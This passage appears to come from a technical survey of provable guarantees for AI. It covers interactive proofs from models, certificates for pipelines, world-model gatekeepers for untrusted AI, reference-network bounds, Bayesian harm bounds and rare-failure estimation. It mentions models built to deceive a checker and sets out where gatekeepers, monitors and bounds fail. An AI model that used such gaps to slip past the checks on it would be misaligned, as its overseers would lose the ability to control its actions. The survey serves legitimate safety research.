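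The model has 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with example proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Example proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from running Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for up to a fixed number of steps. The trained models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the examples contained. Training on rewards needs no example proofs, but it was slow, taking millions of iterations.

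With the best method, the checker rejects 4 per cent of the answers. About a third of these are wrong, and the rest are right but have faulty proofs. A user needs a fallback for the rejected answers. Euclid's algorithm would do here, since it computes both the answer and the proof almost instantly. The experiment is evidence that a network can learn to supply proofs, but this problem does not need a network.

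Amit and colleagues use a much more general definition. The checker may question the model over several rounds and use random numbers. It can then accept a wrong answer with a small probability, called the *soundness error*. For example, to test whether AB = C, the checker can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two sides agree at most half the time, so the chance that twenty independent tests all miss the mistake is at most about one in a million.

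This limit on wrong answers holds for every input and every model, even one built to deceive the checker. The share of answers that a model proves, however, is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a shift in the inputs can reduce it without making the checker less reliable.

Amit and colleagues credit Shamir with the theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. These problems include deciding who wins a game that lasts a limited number of moves, so a checker would not have to read every line of play. But the model might need an enormous amount of computation to answer the checker's questions. In the experiments, each task also needs its own model.

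Nobody knows how to write a checker for translations or diagnoses. A person could check them instead, but the classical theory assumes that the checker carries out every test exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies what changes when a human reviewer makes mistakes. As with language models, a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same wrong answers.

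### Proofs about the steps around a language model

A program can prove facts about the calculations that lead to an answer even when nobody can check the whole answer. Koomullil calls this *computational verification*. For instance, a program can prove that the supported claims in an answer carry exactly 82.3 per cent of the total weight. *Semantic verification*, which means proving that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, would require a formal description of the world.

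The certificates list their assumptions by name. Some are mathematics that somebody could still formalise, and some are standard assumptions of cryptography. Five will always remain, including the assumption that a language model correctly judged whether a source supports a claim. A program can automatically reject any certificate that depends on an assumption the user does not accept. Listing the assumptions keeps them from being hidden in a confidence score, though it does not make them more likely to be true.

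One of Koomullil's theorems combines the certificates for successive steps. Suppose step i makes a decision that stays the same if its input changes by less than a margin mᵢ, and multiplies any change by at most gᵢ before passing it on. A change of size ε at the start then reaches step i with a size of at most ε · g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁. No decision changes as long as ε is below

the smallest value of mᵢ / (g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁).

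Suppose the margins are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the first two steps have factors of 2 and 3. Dividing each margin by the factors of all earlier steps gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15. The smallest value is 0.15, so the pipeline makes the same decisions after any initial change smaller than that, though those decisions may all be wrong. Koomullil has compiled a machine-checked version for two steps but has only specified the general case.

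### A model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, takes a more ambitious approach and proposes supplying the missing description of the world. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound a probability, for example by showing that a power line overloads at most once in a million hours.

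Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, set out to build a *gatekeeper* along these lines. For a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid, the gatekeeper would let another AI system act only within limits that the gatekeeper can prove safe, even if the other system is entirely untrusted. During operation, a monitor could also compare observations with the world model's predictions and switch to a fallback when they disagree.

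Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can make such models accurate enough for the dangers that matter most. A proof applies to a model, and living bodies and societies are too complicated to model precisely. Even a perfect model would need very accurate measurements of the system's present state. If small differences double every second, an uncertainty of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 seconds.

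Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied by appealing to verified numerical computing. Interval arithmetic deals with part of the problem, because it also works for quantities that are uncertain in the real world. If a car's brakes slow it at between 4 and 6 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s is between 8.3 and 12.5 metres. But that range for the brakes is an assumption. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s², and it would then need 50 metres to stop. Verified computing proves what follows from the stated equations and ranges, but Dickson mainly doubts whether these describe the world.

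A later reply by Ammann (2025), *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends guarantees relative to a model. Such a model can be cautious instead of exact. A controller that always assumes braking of 4 m/s² will usually predict the wrong stopping distance, but it keeps the car safe whenever the brakes achieve at least that. The bounds for learned dynamics follow the same principle by treating a proven model error as a disturbance.

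World models are a convincing substitute for the equation where engineers can set a worst-case limit that is reliable but still leaves the system room to act. They can often do this for brakes and power lines, but nobody has a comparable limit for how a million people will react to a persuasive message. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would be sound, but a gatekeeper using it would have to block every message. World models therefore look much more promising for narrow physical tasks than for a general assistant.

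### An older network as the reference

Suppose an organisation already relies on a network and its developers find an improvement. The new version may be better on average but worse on some inputs, and no equation can reveal which ones. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, limit the possible damage by comparing each new prediction with the old network's. For every class, the method guarantees that

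new probability ≥ e^(−H) · old probability,

where H is a limit that someone chooses in advance. With H = 0.05, the factor is 0.951. A class with an old probability of 0.8 then keeps at least 0.761.

The standard loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right class. Taking logarithms of the guarantee shows that the loss rises by at most H, whichever class is right. The program can therefore enforce the limit without knowing the right class. A further limit applies to the average over all predictions made in one call.

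The method keeps the old network's weights and lets a learned component adjust the network's intermediate values as it runs. A checker must bound how much each adjustment can affect the final prediction. In the main test, the network has 32 layers and the adjustments begin halfway through. A general limit allows a change to grow by a factor of 1.386 per layer, or about 130 times over 15 layers, so most adjustments would appear too risky. The checker instead computes tighter limits that hold only near the path the calculation takes. If the check fails, the program uses the old network's output for the entire call.

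Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez tested this on ogbn-arxiv, a benchmark in which a network classifies research papers using the citations between them. The average loss fell by 0.0065, which is like raising the probability of the right class from 0.700 to 0.705. They estimate this is 61 per cent of the largest gain possible within the limits. With 95 per cent confidence, the loss rises by more than 0.002 in at most 0.95 per cent of calls. The corresponding limit on predictions that change from right to wrong is 0.51 per cent. Unlike the guarantee above, these two limits are statistical and apply only to inputs like those in the test.

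A simpler method offers the same protection. Any prediction that stays within the limit is a mixture of the old prediction, with weight e^(−H), and some other prediction, so it is enough to correct the network's output and leave its inside alone. A learned corrector that did this reduced the loss by 0.0056 and took 1.25 times as long as the old network. Reference-Tail Trust, which adjusts the inside of the network, reduced the loss slightly more but took 1.42 times as long as the old network.

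The guarantee limits how far the new network can depart from the old one, not its error. With H = 0.05, if the old network gave the right class a probability of only 0.01, the new one may give it 0.0095 and still pass. The limit also prevents large improvements. The other classes together must keep at least 0.951 · 0.99 of the probability, so no correction could raise the right class from 0.01 to more than about 0.058. The limit also means that the predicted label can change only where the old network's two highest probabilities were within about 0.051 of each other.

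No check of this type can prove an improvement unless something links the available data to the right answers. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the new network raises the probability of one class, it must lower that of another, which may be the right one. If the old network had a bound on its loss, adding H would give a bound for the new one. Without such a bound, the new network can meet the guarantee and still make the old network's mistakes.

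### Bounding the probability of harm

A program that cannot determine the right action may still be able to reject dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose bounding the probability of harm before each action. The program considers many theories of how the world works, each of which predicts both the observations so far and the harm an action would cause. It gives each theory a *prior* probability, then updates this to a *posterior* probability as observations arrive.

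For example, suppose an agent in a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and the program considers three theories.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure is normal | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Pressure is high | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The relief pipe is blocked | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.7 per cent. But if the pipe is blocked, the true probability is 50 per cent. To be safe, the program should use the largest probability among the theories it cannot yet rule out.

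A general fact about posteriors determines when it can rule one out. If a theory is true, the quantity

prior of the theory / posterior of the theory

starts at 1 and cannot grow on average as observations arrive. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, by the same inequality that limits false alarms in Cao and colleagues' monitor. The program can discard every theory whose posterior has fallen below a twentieth of its prior, and with a probability of at least 95 per cent it never discards the true one.

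For the blocked pipe, this threshold is 0.005. Its posterior is still 0.01, so the bound on the probability of harm is 50 per cent and the program should not open the valve. If further measurements lower the posterior to 0.003, and the other two theories remain, the bound drops to 2 per cent. The guarantee covers the entire run and every action the program might consider.

This strength depends on the strong assumption that one of the theories is true. Suppose the real danger is a faulty pressure sensor, which none of the three theories includes. The observations may then make normal pressure look almost certain, and the program would report a bound of 0.1 per cent for an action that is likely to cause an explosion. A larger set of theories is less likely to omit the real danger, but it takes more computation and may retain a theory under which almost any action is harmful. The theories must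 also define harm, so this approach also faces the difficulty of writing a specification.

The probabilities may be hard to estimate when failures are rare. If 1,000 trials produce no failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 successes in a row. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

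*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials needed by drawing the inputs that cause failures more often than they occur in use. If the program draws them 1,000 times as often, it counts each failure as a thousandth of one. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling was more accurate than a method that extrapolates from the network's internal activity, and both were better than ordinary sampling for very rare outputs. Neither method gives a proven upper bound. If the altered distribution hardly ever produces the inputs that cause a second type of failure, the estimate will usually leave that type out.

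A test with a few thousand requests may miss serious failures that appear when a model in use receives millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests. The forecast depends on the trend in the highest probabilities continuing beyond the test, and on users sending the kinds of requests that the test contained.
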